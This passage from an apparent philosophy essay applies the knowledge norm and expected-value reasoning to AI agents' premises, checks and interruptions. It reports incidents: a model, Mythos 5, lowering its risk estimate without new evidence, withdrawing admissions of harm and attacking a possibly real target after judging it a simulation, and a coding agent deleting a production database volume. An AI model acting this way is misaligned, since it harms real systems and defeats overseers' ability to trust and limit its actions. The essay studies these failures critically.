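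False alarms make a check less valuable. Suppose a check on databases had the same error rates as Althoubi's command checker, and the agent gave up whenever it got a warning. With a loss of 9, the check's maximum value would fall from 0.18 to about 0.07 with 10.0% false alarms, or 0.10 with 7.0%. This is the worst case, since an agent that gets a warning can usually investigate further before giving up.

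### When the agent still does not know

Sometimes no practical check will settle the question. The agent may then reason from a known probability and should record it as a probability for later steps.

Mythos 5 shows how an agent can abuse this option. In a rerun of the incident, Anthropic asked it for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. At 5%, going ahead would be worthwhile only if attacking a real target were less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise was good. When asked why it was proceeding despite the risk, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and, with no new information, lowered it to between 1% and 2%, which raises the limit to between 49 and 99 times. In reruns where the model admitted some possibility of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7%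 of the time.

An expected-value calculation is useless if the agent adjusts a credence to suit its plan. Hawthorne and Stanley's reply to Schiffer rules out this adjustment because it ties the probability to what the agent knows, and the model's knowledge had not changed.

The agent can also ask someone. This is partly a check, and it is only as good as the person's information. An engineer who relies on the same out-of-date inventory will give the same wrong answer. Asking for permission is different because the answer can make the premise true. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane whether it could delete the volume, and Crane had agreed, it would have gained permission, but it still wouldn't have known that the deletion would affect only staging.

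Another possibility is to change the action so that less depends on the premise. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API after the incident. If an undo option reduces the loss from 99 to 9, the expected value of deleting the database rises from −1.00 to 0.80. However, the agent would also have to check the premise that the undo option works, and know that it is true.

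If none of this is possible, the agent should leave the database alone and tell someone why, even though this frees no disk space. With a loss of 99, the calculated value of deleting the database is no higher than that of leaving it alone, which is 0.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' written rules cover the same situations, mostly without mentioning knowledge. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and suggests that Claude ask while continuing to work, or keep its choices reversible. But it calls for special caution about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This is close to the calculation above, in which the value of a check depends on the time and effort it takes and on the possible loss.

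The constitution also tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. An agent that followed this advice would check whether its choice was p-dependent, where p is "this is a simulation". Mythos 5 instead noted several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. That can be a good reason to ignore the question when the step is harmless, as it was on those occasions, but not when the step is an attack.

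In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking for more information. A model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm. The knowledge norm would require the model to keep treating the assumption as an assumption. Both companies therefore seem closer to Gerken's view that the support a premise needs varies with context than to a requirement of knowledge in every case.

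More specific rules can leave gaps. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent's instructions forbade destructive commands in Git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. That rule did not cover deleting a storage volume, which the agent afterwards described as far worse. The instructions for the Philadelphia task banned several kinds of action but not sending a form. A rule about premises would also cover actions that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to enforce, because software can recognise a Git command far more easily than a premise the agent does not know to be true.

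An agent may also become less likely to follow written rules of either kind as it works. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder, just before one of its harmful actions, of which systems were part of the exercise. That fell to 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems an agent uses should enforce limits. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he emphasized those systems more than the model's decision. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent assumed.

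### Interruptions and emergencies

One objection is that an agent required to know all its premises would constantly stop to ask questions. People who have to approve hundreds of commands may also stop reading them, and their approval would then no longer catch mistakes.

The calculation gives a partial answer. Suppose an agent has 1,000 databases, each with a 0.98 probability of being a test copy. If the loss from deleting a live one is 9, deleting them all has an expected value of 800. Reading each log first, which subtracts 0.05 per database, raises this to 930. Asking an engineer about each one instead, which subtracts 0.30 per database, lowers it to 680, so the agent should not ask. If the loss is 99, asking is still worth 680, while deleting them all is worth −1,000 and leaving them all alone is worth 0. An agent should therefore make low-effort checks often and interrupt people mainly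 when a mistake would do a lot of harm. The agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment, however, asked hardly more often when a mistake would do more harm.

In the first case, the knowledge norm doesn't forbid deleting the databases without asking, because the agent may know the probability and act on that. The objection is more serious for a version of the norm that requires an agent to know its action will do no harm. Few agents could meet that requirement, for the same reasons that Moses's guarantee is so demanding.

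In an emergency, holding back also does damage. Suppose a disk is almost full, and the company's shop will go offline before anyone can check the database. If the outage counts as a loss of 5, leaving the database alone is worth −5, while deleting it is worth −1.00 even when the possible loss is 99. The action threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and the agent should delete. It can do so without breaking the norm by reasoning from the known probability and the harm of waiting. On Fantl and McGrath's condition, it may now even know that the database is a test copy, since deleting is better than holding back both at the known probability and on the assumption that the database is a test copy. Gaining knowledge this way is as odd as losing it because an easy check is available, and for the same reason.

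"This is an emergency" is also a premise, and an agent under pressure to finish a task has an incentive to accept it too easily. Neither Crane nor Anthropic describes any urgency that would have justified the actions in these incidents. The PocketOS agent had encountered a mismatched credential in a test environment and could have waited until Crane was available.

### Checks that rest on other premises

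Any check relies on something the agent has not checked, such as whether the access log is complete or whether the tool that reads it works. If the agent had to check every such assumption first, it would never delete anything.

A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that an agent can know something without first knowing that its source is reliable. If the log is complete and the agent reads it properly, it can know that the database has received no orders, just as people know things by looking without first testing their eyesight. But the reply doesn't settle when the agent should stop checking. Expected value gives a clearer answer. After the imperfect check described earlier, the remaining expected loss was about 0.002 × 99, or 0.20, so no further check would be worth more than that.

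The incidents suggest that an agent's choice of checks matters more than the number it runs. Besides Mythos 5, Anthropic examined an internal research model that spent a significant amount of time testing whether its internet connection was real. The model concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Most of its evidence pointed to a real connection, but almost anything a model could find online would also be consistent with a replica. Similarly, when security scanners installed Mythos 5's package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

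A check is useful if it would probably have come out differently had the premise been false. An agent could also decide in advance which results would count against the premise, so that they are harder to explain away afterwards. The research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped at once. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

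### Whether expected value is enough

Most of the advice so far follows from expected value without mentioning knowledge. An agent can use an expected-value calculation to work out which premises matter, what a check is worth and when to stop checking. Someone could reasonably conclude that the knowledge norm only restates this advice more vaguely, and that a designer should give an agent the calculation instead.

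The norm is more useful for deciding what goes into the calculation. An agent that has already accepted "this is a simulation" will calculate that an attack does no harm, which is correct given that premise. The norm requires the agent to ask whether it is entitled to leave out the possibility that the situation is real. An expected-value rule can include the same requirement by allowing only well-supported probabilities, but an agent that applies the rule to whatever probabilities it has will get no warning when they are poorly supported.

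Mythos 5 might have misapplied either standard. A model that can argue its estimate down from 5% to 1% could presumably also convince itself that it knows it is in a simulation. In some reruns, Anthropic added evidence that the internet connection was real. Just before the model committed to its plan, this raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, as often as before, so improving the model's estimate would not help unless its actions depended on that estimate.

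When the model read in a tool result that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. In effect, it went ahead unless it knew that the target was real. Under the knowledge norm, it could have relied on the target being simulated only if it knew that it was. Expected-value reasoning would also require the model to establish this before an attack that could do serious damage, since even a small chance of hitting a real company would be enough reason to stop.
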